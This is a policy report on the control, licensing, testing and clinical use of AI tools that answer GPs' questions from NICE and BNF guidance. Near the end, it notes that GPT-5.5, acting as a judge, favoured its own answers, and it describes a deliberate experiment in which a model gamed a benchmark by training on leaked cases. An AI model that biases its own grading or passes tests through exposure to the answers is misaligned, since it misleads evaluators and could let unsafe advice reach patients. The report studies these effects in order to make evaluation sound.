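No prominent organisation seems to be calling for NICE to certify clinicians' tools, or for the NHS to build one, but both ideas follow from existing practice. Suppliers can use NICE's *Use of our content in the UK form* to ask its experts to check that a product uses NICE content accurately and in the right context. Certification would make that check compulsory and require it again when the product changed. NICE also buys access to the BNF so that NHS clinicians can read it without paying, and a tool that answers prescribing questions could be a similar shared service.

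### What NICE's licence covers

Most reuse of NICE guidance in the UK is free under an open licence, but that licence does not cover use with AI. A supplier that wants to use AI on the guidance has to apply for a separate licence and get the text through NICE's application programming interface (API), which lets one computer system request data from another. NICE charges nothing for use within the UK. Its guide to the service, last revised in July 2023, listed an overseas fee of £40,000 a year.

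Under the arrangement, NICE knows who is using its text, and a supplier that breaks the terms can lose access, but this gives much less assurance about the answers. According to the 2023 guide, NICE judges applications on their demands on its resources, their fit with its objectives, the risk to its business, the legitimacy of the applicant's business model, and whether the use is in the UK. The list does not include accuracy, although the guide predates the present AI terms and applicants must describe what they plan to do. In its open licence, NICE also refuses to endorse any product or accept liability for errors. A trust should therefore treat a supplier's NICE licence as proof only that the supplier obtained the text properly.

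The open licence bars users from changing the wording or structure of an individual recommendation, which would be awkward for an AI supplier. A passage finder could easily comply, but a summariser is designed to reword text. To apply the same principle to AI, NICE could require tools to show the original recommendation in full beside any summary. This would cost suppliers little and save clinicians a click, though they might still not read the original.

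Copyright is a limited tool for this purpose. It protects NICE's wording but not the medical facts, so it does little about a general chatbot that learned those facts from many web pages. NICE's *Reuse of public sector information policy and complaints procedure* (2025) explains that NICE is also subject to the Re-use of Public Sector Information Regulations 2015. Under these regulations, a public body must not set conditions that unnecessarily restrict reuse or competition, and it can make an exclusive deal only where a service in the public interest needs one. NICE can set terms for everyone, but it would struggle to give one company sole rights to its guidelines.

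### The BNF belongs to someone else

NICE pays for the NHS to read the BNF but does not own it. The copyright belongs to the Royal Pharmaceutical Society, BMJ Group and the publishing arm of the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health, according to Pharmaceutical Press' *Information for prospective data licensing customers about BNF and BNFC content*. None of them is a public body, so the 2015 regulations do not apply.

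Pharmaceutical Press' *Use of BNF + BNFC content in artificial intelligence platforms and tools* states that no organisation has permission to use BNF content in an AI product, and advises caution about any supplier that claims to have it. Pharmaceutical Press' *Information regarding NHS Users* adds that NHS access is read-only, that computerised decision support always needs a licence from the publishers, and that NHS procurement teams must check that suppliers have one. The publishers also require a licence to insert links to the BNF into a computer system, so a tool that declined to give a dose of apixaban and linked to the BNF instead would need their agreement.

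Refusing a licence is the strictest control anyone exercises over national guidance in the UK. No supplier can then publish a garbled dose under the BNF's name with the publishers' consent. But a GP will still ask for the dose, and the tool will have to take it from manufacturers' product information or, if it is badly designed, from what the LLM learned in training. Errors may therefore still reach patients.

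NICE has some bargaining power as the customer. UKSG's *NHS access to BNF content secured for a further 12 years* (2021) reports the award of the current contract, which should therefore run until about 2033. Anyone who wants public control of prescribing answers before then has to persuade NICE to buy AI rights and the publishers to sell them.

### Guidance that software can read

Control of the source is worth more if the source is in a form that software can use reliably. At present a supplier receives documents written for people and cuts them into passages. In Lewis and colleagues' deep vein thrombosis example, the LLM still had to notice that a month of symptoms exceeds the 14-day limit. NICE could publish the same recommendation as a structured record, perhaps like this:

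| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Treatment | Dissolving the clot through a catheter |
| Strength | Consider |
| Patients | Symptomatic clot in the veins of the pelvis and upper thigh |
| Limits | Symptoms for less than 14 days; low risk of bleeding; good general function; life expectancy of a year or more |
| Version | Date of this wording |
| Replaced by | Empty until NICE changes or withdraws it |

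Ordinary code could then compare 30 days with 14 and rule the patient out, without the LLM interpreting anything. The last two fields would let a tool show the date of its source and exclude superseded ones. Some recommendations will not fit this format, because criteria such as "good general function" require clinical judgement.

NICE is building a system of roughly this kind. Its *Knowledge Platform business case addendum* (2026), a paper for its July board, reports a working first version that stores guidance as linked components and can search them by keyword or meaning. The team, which includes Amazon's cloud computing arm, first planned to model only the recommendations but widened the work to include other parts of the guidance. The aims in a draft of NICE's *Corporate Business Plan 2026/27* include a new API and supply to outside systems such as electronic health records. The draft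 sets a March 2027 deadline for the first phase. The government's target was the end of September 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) economic growth goals* (2026).

### From a new guideline to a corrected answer

Suppose NICE published a change like its 2021 atrial fibrillation update, under the terms in its 2023 guide, and a GP then asked a tool which anticoagulant to offer.

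The new text is available through the API immediately, but the supplier's system has to fetch it. Licensees must refresh web pages at least every 24 hours and other stored information at least every seven days, or immediately if NICE asks. Elsevier, a large medical publisher, fetches NICE guidelines daily for its clinical search engine. A slower supplier could show clinicians the old advice for up to seven days without breaking the terms.

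To correct the answer after fetching the new guideline, the supplier still has to divide it into passages, add them to both indexes, delete the old passages and clear any saved answers. If the supplier forgets to delete the old passages, the software may retrieve both versions, and it could easily rank the 2014 passage higher when a question mentions warfarin. Once the supplier has rerun its tests and released the update, the GP should see apixaban or a similar drug recommended first, with the new guideline's date beside it.

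NICE may learn of a failure quite late. NICE's *Appendix B* requires licensees to report each month that they have refreshed their copy and installed new content. A popular tool could answer many questions between reports. At the rate of use assumed in the staged authorisation example, 30,000 GPs would get about 450 answers on anticoagulants a day, or 2,250 in a working week. The monthly report also covers only the text that a supplier has installed, not the tool's answers about it.

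NICE could shorten this at little expense by sending suppliers a list of changed and withdrawn recommendations before publication, with a deadline for each. Suppliers would confirm when they had updated their indexes, and if a supplier missed a deadline, its tool would decline questions on that topic. The BNF needs to do the same for urgent dose changes. Its update on 9 June 2026 included two dose changes and four other changes that Pharmaceutical Press (2026) classed as significant.

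The longer delays come before publication. NICE's draft plan sets a target of publishing 70% of small guideline updates within 154 working days (about seven months) of starting work. Even a tool with perfect version control would repeat the old advice until then. NICE aims to have a test method for retiring out-of-date guidelines by the end of 2026, which would at least let a tool show a GP that no current guideline exists. It also plans to consider all 521 of its current technology appraisals for inclusion in its guidelines by January 2027. Including them would help suppliers whose libraries, like the one Lewis and colleagues built, contain the guidelines but not the appraisals.

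### What NICE's AI work covers

NICE's AI plan for 2026/27, *Unlocking Growth by Enabling Safe AI Innovation*, has three parts: using AI to transform NICE's own work, advising companies that use AI to prepare evidence, and evaluating AI products for the NHS. The knowledge platform belongs to the first part, although outside suppliers would also benefit from it. NICE mentions "content partnerships" as a way to use its guidance, but the plan does not include a tool for answering clinicians' questions or a scheme for certifying such tools made by others.

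NICE's evaluations for the NHS have mostly concerned software that reads images. Healthcare Today's *NICE recommends AI tools to help spot prostate cancer* (2026) reports that the latest draft recommends five tools that help radiology services detect prostate cancer. NICE intends to define which AI technologies it will assess, so it could still include clinical information tools.

NICE's Evidence Standards Framework comes closer. It sorts digital health technologies by risk and impact and sets out what evidence each group should have. It broadly covers products that guide clinical decisions, so a trust could reasonably use it to question the supplier of a dose adviser, and probably of a summariser. But NICE wrote it to help people decide what to buy. A supplier can claim to meet the framework without NICE having examined the product, and the framework is too general to settle whether an answer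 about apixaban reflects the guidance.

NICE's most relevant methods are for internal use. Sonabend-Friend, Merchant and colleagues describe a guide for testing LLMs that would help NICE staff assess evidence and write guidance, in *Governance and Safeguards to Evaluate Generative AI Tools at NICE*. Testers set their measures of success in advance, keep the data used to adjust a tool separate from the data used to judge it, and record every setting. A tool then moves from a proof of concept to shadow testing, where it runs alongside real work without affecting it. An outside reviewer prompted NICE to add more on who is accountable. So far, the guide's users have tested tools for interpreting evidence and committee discussions. However, nothing in the method is specific to NICE, and it is more demanding than anything in the published criteria for licensing NICE's text to a supplier.

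The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research institute, wrote *Care and consideration* (2026) in partnership with NICE. The study is also about internal tools, and examines the conditions under which NICE could adopt, evaluate and govern AI ethically. NICE (2026) recorded in a contract notice that it would pay £40,000 for about two months' work. The study is useful for understanding how a public body should govern its own use of AI, and would matter a great deal if NICE ever supplied a tool. It does not show that NICE has assessed, or plans to assess, the tools GPs use.

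### Scotland, France and Singapore

Scotland has gone furthest towards public supply. Healthcare Improvement Scotland, the public body that includes the national guideline programme, also runs the Right Decision Service, a platform of websites and apps where health boards publish guidelines, care pathways and calculators. The service developed around text that people had written and approved, so it is closer to the passage finder than to the summariser. But it shows that one public body can write guidance and run the software that delivers it, and its library would be a natural source for a generative tool.

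In France, the Haute Autorité de Santé, the counterpart to NICE, writes guidelines, approves databases of medicines and certifies prescribing software. A 2011 law made that certificate compulsory. When the requirement was challenged in the Snitem and Philips France case, the European Court of Justice held that if a software function is a medical device with the EU's conformity mark, a member state cannot require a further national certificate before sale. A compulsory NICE certificate would meet the same objection in Northern Ireland. A health service that asks for a certificate only when it buys is in a stronger position, because uncertified products can still be sold to other buyers.

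In Singapore, the Agency for Care Effectiveness, part of the health ministry, issues clinical guidance, while Synapxe, a state-owned technology company, builds systems for the public hospitals, including generative AI tools for staff. The people who write guidance therefore do not have to develop software. This arrangement is also easier in a country with three public hospital groups than in England, which has hundreds of trusts and thousands of practices.

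### The case against public control

Supplying a tool would be expensive for NICE. Its draft budget for 2026/27 is £94.7 million, from which it still has to find savings of about £1.75 million, and it expects to employ fewer than 800 people. A clinical information tool needs engineers, safety staff and someone on call at night to deal with failures. Unless ministers provided more money, the funding would come out of guideline work, and a well-run tool would not make up for guidelines that had gone out of date.

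Public bodies may also improve software more slowly than companies that lose customers when they fall behind. NICE confirmed that it would withdraw its own BNF app after the publishers launched a faster one, according to European Pharmaceutical Review's *New improved BNF and BNFC app launched*. Pharmaceutical Press' *BNF Partnership announces closure of FormularyComplete* (2025) explains that the publishers were closing their software for local drug lists to concentrate on content. Two examples are not enough to establish a pattern, but both organisations decided that they were better at writing guidance than at maintaining software. The objection applies much less to licensing, which leaves the software to suppliers.

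A single national tool could also spread one mistake to every practice at once. Competing products offer some protection, because a GP might notice that two of them disagree. This protection is weaker if the products use the same LLM and draw on the same feed, because an error in NICE's structured data would reach all of them. In 2025/26, NICE had to correct three guideline publications after release. However, NICE could correct a shared record once for everybody, whereas nobody can be sure that a correction will reach every supplier that holds a private copy.

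The conflict of interest is harder to remove. If NICE certified tools and one gave a dangerous answer, the fault might lie in the tool or in an ambiguous NICE recommendation, so NICE would be judging its own wording. If it also supplied a tool, it would be competing with companies whose licences it grants. Separating these roles would resolve most of the conflict. NICE could license the text and write the correct answers to a set of difficult questions, and an assessor with no stake in the guidance could mark every tool against those answers, including any tool the NHS had built.

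## Can testing show that the answers are safe?

All four views depend on testing at some point. A trust filling in a hazard log needs to know how often the tool is dangerously wrong, an approved body needs clinical evidence, and a regulator needs grounds for moving a tool up a stage. For one version of the tool and one mix of questions, a good test can show that dangerous answers are rarer than a stated rate, but not that they never happen. The tests published so far support weaker claims than their best scores suggest.

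### The test on NICE guidelines

Lewis and colleagues ran the most relevant of these tests on the system they had built from 300 NICE guidelines. They tested its passage search separately from its written answers.

To test the search, the team needed thousands of questions, each with a known right passage. They had GPT-4.1-Nano, a small OpenAI LLM, read each passage and write a question that someone might ask to find it. The team left out passages such as lists of committee members, used 15% of the questions to tune the keyword index, and kept 7,901 for the test. With both indexes and the reordering model, the right passage came first for 81% of questions and was in the top ten for 99.1%. With the keyword index alone, the figures were 48% and 89%.

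To test the written answers, the team compiled 70 questions by hand, each with a reference answer from a single guideline. For example, one question is which factors make a newborn more likely to develop significant jaundice, and the reference answer lists four. Five general LLMs answered the questions, once with the ten retrieved passages and once without. GPT-4.1-Mini, one of the five, then scored the faithfulness of every answer.

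| Model | Faithfulness without passages | Faithfulness with ten passages |
|---|---|---|
| O4-Mini | 34.8% | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.6% | 99.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.9% | 99.1% |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | 56.6% | 98.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 55.0% | 98.3% |

O4-Mini's gain of 64.7 percentage points, the study's best-known result, exaggerates the benefit of giving a model the retrieved passages. Without them, a model may say something true that isn't in NICE's text, and the score counts that as unsupported. Claude Sonnet 4 offers a fairer comparison. It scored 88.3% when it could search NICE's website, and about 11 points more when it was given the retrieved passages instead.

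Seven NHS clinicians, from specialties including general practice, emergency medicine and psychiatry, then marked two of the models on the same 70 questions. They gave 1 for a complete answer, 0.5 for a partial one and 0 for a wrong one, and separately marked each answer safe or unsafe. GPT-4.1 scored 98.7% for accuracy, and clinicians marked an average of 1.0 of its answers unsafe. O4-Mini scored 96.6%, and clinicians marked an average of 3.0 of its answers unsafe. No clinician marked any answer wrong.

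The model with the highest faithfulness score gave three times as many unsafe answers as the other model. Lewis and colleagues explain that most of the unsafe answers were incomplete; for example, they left out part of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness covers only what an answer includes. In the case of the 78-year-old woman, a tool could give her GP the normal dose of apixaban and the three conditions for lowering it, but omit the separate rule on creatinine clearance. The answer would score 100% because every statement would match the product information, but she would get double the right dose.

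It would be safer to say that the system can reduce fabrication than to treat the near-perfect scores as confirmation that it can prevent it, as the study does. Invented statements were rare on these questions, and the worst faithfulness score came from a marking error, in which GPT-4.1-Mini misread the indentation in a guideline on thyroid tests and penalised a correct answer. But an LLM is most likely to make something up when the guidance doesn't cover the question, and the team did not test whether their system would decline such questions. They also did not test questions that need more than one guideline. They acknowledge both gaps and accept that some risk of invented content remains.

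The perfect retrieval scores on the 70 questions are also limited evidence, because the set is small. If the search misses the right passage for 0.9% of questions, as it did in the larger test, it still has about an even chance of missing none in a set of 70.

These models are all more than a year old, and current ones may well omit less. But a faithfulness score would still be the wrong measure for a supplier to offer as proof of safety.

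### What each measure can detect

A buyer needs several measures because each can look good while the patient gets the wrong dose.

| Measure | What it counts | How the apixaban answer could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval recall | Share of questions for which the search finds the right passage | The LLM misreads the passage |
| Retrieval precision | Share of the retrieved passages that are relevant | Ten relevant passages lack the one on kidney function |
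| Faithfulness | Share of the answer's statements that the passages support | The answer omits a rule, or the passages are out of date |
| Correctness | Share of answers that agree with current guidance | The GP didn't mention itraconazole |
| Omission | Share of essential points that the answers leave out | The answer includes everything, plus a wrong dose |
| Severity of harm | How badly a patient could suffer if the clinician followed the answer | The markers underestimate the risk of a bleed |
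| Correct refusal | Share of unanswerable questions that the tool declines | The tool answers a question it should answer, but wrongly |
| Consistency | Share of questions that get the same advice when someone repeats or rewords them | The tool gives 5 mg every time |

Tests should report a tool's refusal score alongside the share of answerable questions it answers, because a tool that declined every question would have a perfect refusal score but be useless.

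Testing for consistency takes more work than people expect. If a tool gets the apixaban question right 19 times out of 20, a tester who asks once has a 95% chance of missing the fault, and one who asks ten times still has a 60% chance. A tester would have to ask 59 times to have a 95% chance of seeing it. Many LLMs have a setting that reduces random variation. Lewis and colleagues set it to zero where they could, but O4-Mini did not offer it. The setting also doesn't stop answers from varying when a GP phrases the question differently.

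### Tests that measure harm

High exam scores are poor evidence that a system's answers are safe. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026), which proposes a way to score medical answers with a panel of LLMs, cites a system that scored 95% on a standard set of biomedical research questions. It also cites an evaluation in which doctors judged 5% to 13% of chatbots' answers to real patients' questions unsafe. Doctors and patients ask different questions, so the second figure doesn't apply to a clinical information tool, but it shows how much results from the two kinds of test can differ.

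In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a test that focuses on harm, and later revised it with models from 2026. Its 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, are based on real messages in which primary care doctors at Stanford Health Care asked a specialist for advice. The team changed details so that nobody could identify the patients. They then used eight LLMs to generate good and bad actions a doctor might take in each case, and condensed these to a total of 4,249.

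Three doctors independently rated every action from 1 to 9. A 9 meant that omitting the action could cause severe harm, a 1 meant that taking it could cause severe harm, and middle ratings meant that the balance was unclear. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors agreed. In one case, a patient with advanced melanoma had reacted badly to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, and wanted to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and consulting the oncologist and an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested going ahead with the infusion slowly and giving other drugs to dampen the reaction.

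Across 20 LLMs and four clinical RAG tools, the share of cases with potential for severe harm ranged from 2.9% to 24.6%, compared with 37% for doing nothing. The clinical RAG tools had the lowest rates, which were too similar to rank. Omissions made up more than 80% of the severe errors. Lewis and colleagues had found the same pattern with British guidelines, simpler questions and different models, which makes it the best-supported finding in this field. A supplier that tests only for invented statements will therefore miss most severe errors.

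Wu and colleagues warn against reading the percentages as rates of harm in real care. The cases were puzzling enough for a doctor to ask a specialist, while many questions to a clinical information tool are simple look-ups. The marking was also strict. It often counted an action as missing if the answer only implied it, and many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A trust therefore can't use the 2.9% to estimate how often a tool would mislead a GP about apixaban, but the figure does show that the best systems still make serious errors.

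The team also tested consistency. For each case, specialists chose ten changes that should make no difference to the advice, such as an extra item in the medical history. Every model did worse on the altered cases, although the clinical RAG tools declined less than the general LLMs.

Another kind of test asks doctors which of two answers they prefer. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, took 620 questions that American doctors had put to OpenEvidence, the service that left the UK in April. They had 149 doctors compare answers from OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro without knowing which was which. Each doctor saw questions from their own specialty. The main result was a win difference:

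(wins − losses) ÷ comparisons

For accuracy, this came to +25% for OpenEvidence, about −2% for Claude and for Gemini, and −21% for GPT-5.5.

The other prominent comparison reached the opposite conclusion. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that a team at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, found that general models beat both OpenEvidence and UpToDate's AI tool. The team used 500 questions from two public sets, including HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of health conversations with marking criteria written by doctors. Peer reviewers objected that general models may have seen the answers in training, so the team added 100 questions based on real ones from doctors and had 12 doctors mark the replies. OpenEvidence demanded a retraction, accusing the team of failing to disclose a conflict of interest because the team had earlier asked the company for access to build its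 own tool. The team stands by its study and its disclosures.

OpenEvidence has an interest in the favourable study too, since it ran the survey and paid the doctors who took part. Feng and colleagues, who do not work for the company, specified the analysis in advance and published the questions and ratings, which is a safeguard. But only 1.2% of the 12,000 doctors who received the survey completed it.

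Even if everyone agrees which product gives better answers, that product might not be safe enough. A doctor comparing two answers can prefer one when both are dangerous or both are fine. Such comparisons help a health service choose between products, but they do not provide the error rate required for a hazard log.

Tests of a narrower task can also show which way a tool errs. In *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) examined advice on how urgently patients need care. They found that OpenEvidence leaned towards caution. They also cite an earlier test in which ChatGPT Health, a product for the public, rated 51.6% of true emergencies as less urgent than they were. Excess caution costs money and fills emergency departments, but a health service would usually accept more of it than of the opposite error.

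### Whose questions?

The two comparisons may disagree partly because of where their questions came from. The NYU Langone team, which found that general models did better, drew its real questions from its hospital's own version of ChatGPT, while Feng and colleagues, who found that OpenEvidence did better, drew theirs from OpenEvidence. Doctors may take different problems to different products, and each product may suit the questions its own users ask. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenEvidence also came first on 187 HealthBench questions, though its lead on accuracy fell from 25 points to 14.

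Questions written for a test are usually easier than real ones. When an LLM writes a question from a passage, it tends to reuse the passage's words, which makes the passage easy to find. Lewis and colleagues report that their search generally failed when the question was too vague. A GP with a patient in the room might type "apix dose ckd 78f", without the patient's weight or creatinine. Testing the tool on the 70 curated questions would not show how it handles such a query.

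Even collections of real questions are tidier than what clinicians ask in practice. Feng and colleagues had an LLM lightly rewrite their questions to remove anything that could identify a patient. They also excluded questions from the middle of a conversation, where a clinician often adds the detail that changes the answer. All 620 questions came from one week in June 2026.

A British health service would need British questions, since neither American set reflects NICE guidance or UK dosing. It could collect them through shadow testing, in which the tool's answers go to testers instead of the clinicians who asked. This captures the abbreviations, spelling mistakes and missing details in real questions without giving clinicians wrong answers. Clinicians might still ask different questions once they trust the tool, and no test before launch can include those.

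### How many questions are enough?

The 3/n rule behind the 3,000 checked answers in the staged example also limits what a perfect test score can prove. It comes from a short calculation. If the true rate of dangerous answers is p and the questions are independent of one another, the chance that n questions produce no dangerous answer is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. The upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

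(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3. If p were higher than this limit, the chance of a clean result would be less than 1 in 20.

The table applies the formula to the earlier assumption that 30,000 GPs each ask three questions a day, or 90,000 in total.

| Questions with no dangerous answer | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Dangerous answers a day at that limit |
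|---|---|---|
| 70 | About 4% | About 3,800 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 90 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 9 |

Testing 70 questions cannot rule out a rate that would produce thousands of dangerous answers a day, though the true number could be far lower, or zero.

The study on NICE guidelines found some unsafe answers, so its upper limits are higher. One unsafe answer in 70 is compatible with a true rate of up to 6.6%, and three with a rate of nearly 11%. Using seven clinicians doesn't reduce this uncertainty much, because they all marked the same 70 answers. The average of 1.0 for GPT-4.1 could mean that all seven objected to one answer or that each objected to a different one. Lewis and colleagues suggest, based on the difference between the models' results, that health services should favour models like GPT-4.1, which answer directly, over "reasoning" models like O4-Mini, which work through a problem first.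 But a gap of two answers in 70 could easily be due to chance, so it is too small to justify choosing one type of model over the other.

The formula also assumes that each question is an independent test, but errors tend to cluster by topic. If a tool confuses eGFR with creatinine clearance, it will probably do so for every patient near the threshold. Three hundred apixaban questions that differ only in the patient's age and weight are then closer to one test than to 300.

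Wu and colleagues measured this effect in their test of 1,100 items, which has 11 versions of each of 100 cases. The correlation between results on versions of the same case was between 0.5 and 0.85, where 0 means the results were unrelated and 1 means they were always the same. Statisticians calculate the equivalent number of independent questions by dividing the number of items by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of versions and r is the correlation. This gives 1,100 ÷ 6, or about 183 questions, at the lower correlation and 1,100 ÷ 9.5, or about 116, at the higher. If a system made no severe errors on all 1,100 items, evaluators could therefore claim a severe error rate below roughly 2%, whereas the simple formula would give 0.3%.

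Testers can avoid this by spreading the questions over many topics, patients and clinicians. But a sample that mirrors ordinary use will contain few of the rare questions where mistakes do most damage, so testers should add extra ones and then adjust the overall error rate to reflect ordinary use. Suppose questions about high-risk doses make up 5% of real questions but half of a test of 3,000, and the tool gives six dangerous answers, all about those doses. The raw error rate is 6 ÷ 3,000, or 0.2%. The rate for high-risk doses is 6 ÷ 1,500, or 0.4%, and the rate in ordinary use would be 5% of 0.4%, or 0.02%. A trust should see the last two figures separately, because the lower one could hide a fault that matters a great deal to patients on anticoagulants.

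### A validation plan

The plan below shows how a tool that covers most NICE guidance and gives doses might be tested before launch. The numbers are illustrative, and a regulator might set the limits higher or lower.

| Part of the test | Questions | Standard for passing |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | 7,800 real questions, no more than five from any one clinician | At most 3 answers that could cause severe harm and 60 that could cause moderate harm |
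| High-risk prescribing | 300 for each group of drugs, written by clinicians and pharmacists | No answer that could cause severe harm |
| Hard cases | 500 that involve superseded guidance, several guidelines or a missing detail | At most 1 answer that could cause severe harm |
| No adequate guidance | 300 that the tool should decline | The tool declines at least 95%, and answers at least 90% of the everyday questions that guidance covers |
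| Repeats and rewordings | 100 of the questions above, 59 times each in varied wording | No answer that could cause severe harm |

The first row allows three severe errors because allowing none would fail too many good tools. A tool with a true severe error rate of one in 10,000 would have about a 26% chance of making at least one severe error in 3,000 questions. With 7,800 questions and three severe errors allowed, the same tool would pass about 99% of the time, and a pass would still support a claim that the severe error rate is below one in 1,000. Allowing 60 moderate errors supports a claim that the moderate error rate is below 1%.

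Separate limits on errors at each level of harm are better than a single score. Wu and colleagues combine errors into one score in which a severe error counts 24 times as much as a mild one. This works well for ranking systems, but a tool that recommends a fatal dose could make up for it by making fewer mild errors. A health service should not accept that trade-off when deciding whether to let staff use the tool.

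Suppliers must not see the questions in advance. Wu and colleagues published 30% of their cases and kept the rest private, then deliberately trained one model on the public cases and gave another the answers to them. Both scored almost perfectly on the public cases and much worse on the private ones, so such a gap is a useful sign of cheating or accidental exposure. None of the systems in their main results showed this gap. Secrecy is harder to keep when the tool runs on the supplier's own computers, because every test question passes through them. The team asked the clinical tools' suppliers for connections that stored no data, and a health service could require the same in a contract. If a tool fails, the supplier will want to know why, but once testers have disclosed the questions it got wrong, they need new ones for the next attempt.

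Marking is the most expensive part, and suppliers will be tempted to give it to an LLM, but the evidence on whether LLMs mark reliably is mixed. Feng and colleagues had three LLMs repeat the doctors' comparisons. The LLMs usually chose the same overall winner, but GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and the combined verdict of all three had almost no correlation with the doctors' ranking of the four systems. *No-Harm-Jury* cites a study by Nasser in which different LLMs showed almost no agreement on absolute scores (0.042, where 1 is perfect agreement). In a study by Wu and colleagues, however, the LLMs agreed with doctors about as well as the doctors agreed with one another.

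The results probably differ because the LLM in that last study only had to check whether an answer contained particular actions that doctors had already rated, whereas the other judges had to decide for themselves what made an answer good. Once clinicians have written down what an answer must include, an LLM could reasonably check whether a dose is 2.5 mg or whether the answer mentions creatinine clearance. It should not decide alone whether an unfamiliar answer is dangerous. A spot check of its work cannot support a strong claim either. If clinicians reviewed 300 of the answers that an LLM had passed and found nothing wrong, up to 1% of the answers it passed could still be dangerous.

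For the everyday questions, two clinicians with no stake in the product should mark each answer without knowing which tool wrote it, and a third should settle disagreements. Disagreements will be common. In the OpenEvidence study, doctors who compared the same pair of answers gave ratings within one point of each other on a five-point scale only about three-quarters of the time. At five minutes per answer, two markers would need 1,300 hours between them for the 7,800 questions, which is most of a working year for one person. A country could provide that much staff time, but a practice with four doctors could not.

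Testers then need to break down the results by patient group, clinical topic and type of clinician, since a tool that works well overall may fail for pregnant women or for nurses who phrase questions differently from doctors. But some groups will have too few questions to rule out high error rates. The 620 questions in the OpenEvidence study cover 30 specialties, or about 20 each, and finding no errors in 20 questions rules out only error rates above about 14%. With enough groups, one or two will also look bad by chance. If the tool does poorly in one group, testers should therefore ask more questions of that kind, and the tool should decline such questions from clinicians until the new results are in.

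A tool that passed all of this would have much better evidence than any in the published studies, but that evidence would still cover only its answers. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT who was not involved in either comparison of OpenEvidence with general models, told Spichak that there is not enough evidence to claim that any of these systems improves outcomes for patients. Adam Rodman, a doctor who directs AI programmes at a Boston medical centre, replied in effect that nobody expects that of a reference work. Rodman's point is fair for a tool that only displays NICE's text. But if a tool tells a GP what dose to prescribe, the effect on patients depends on what the GP does with the answer, which testing the answers does not measure.

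## Do clinicians catch wrong answers?

Three of the four views depend on clinicians noticing mistakes in the tool's answers. Supporters of the existing NHS standards treat the GP's reading of the answer as a safeguard, and device law exempts reference software on a similar assumption. A licence could require the tool to show NICE's wording beside a summary, but this protects patients only if somebody compares the two. Staged authorisation relies less on clinicians, at least while pharmacists check the answers.

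### What a check involves

Suppose the tool recommends that the GP give the 78-year-old woman 5 mg of apixaban twice a day, double the correct dose. To stop the error, the GP has to suspect the answer is wrong, open the source, find time to read it and overrule the tool. If GPs managed each step 80% of the time (an invented figure), they would stop only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, of such errors.

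The hardest part is probably becoming suspicious, because 5 mg is the normal dose and so looks right. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, a study of German GP trainees, one trainee said that to notice a mistake "I have to have a certain amount of knowledge". American and Dutch doctors interviewed for *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care* said they check answers against their own knowledge and gut feeling. That may work for a doctor who half-remembers the answer, but a GP who asks because they don't know the dose has much less to check it against.

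People also defer to an algorithm more often when its output is harder to verify, according to research cited in the review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A clinician can quickly look up the normal dose of apixaban, but working out this woman's creatinine clearance takes longer, and in her case the calculation matters.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias, first described in aviation, is the tendency to accept a machine's output when one's own judgement or other evidence should have led to a different decision. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI product. The least experienced radiologists read 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the share fell from 82%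 to 46%. The experimenters built trust by making the first ten suggestions correct, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures can't be applied directly to a good product in daily use.

The most direct test with an LLM is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in summer 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as conventional resources. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

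Doctors who received sound recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who received some flawed ones. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8 to 20). The flawed advice also reduced the share of cases in which the doctor's first-choice diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%.

These averages include three cases in which both groups got sound advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of the other three. The drop is striking because use of the tool was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of the doctors used it. The age of the model, GPT-4o from 2024, matters little here because the researchers chose the errors. The doctors also had more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many GPs get with a patient.

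Some mistakes that doctors make after reading wrong advice are ones they would have made without it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors carried out 260 consultations with simulated patients, some of them with suggestions from a tool that searched more than 1,000 clinical guidelines. The doctors' top three diagnoses included the right one in 75% of consultations with the tool and 62% without it.

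When the tool's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it 56% of the time. But doctors who couldn't see the suggestion still made the same mistake 39% of the time, presumably because a misleading case can lead both a doctor and the tool to the same wrong answer. The 17-point difference is therefore a better estimate of the tool's influence than the 56%, although with so few doctors it could be due to chance. One of the study's authors works for the tool's manufacturer.

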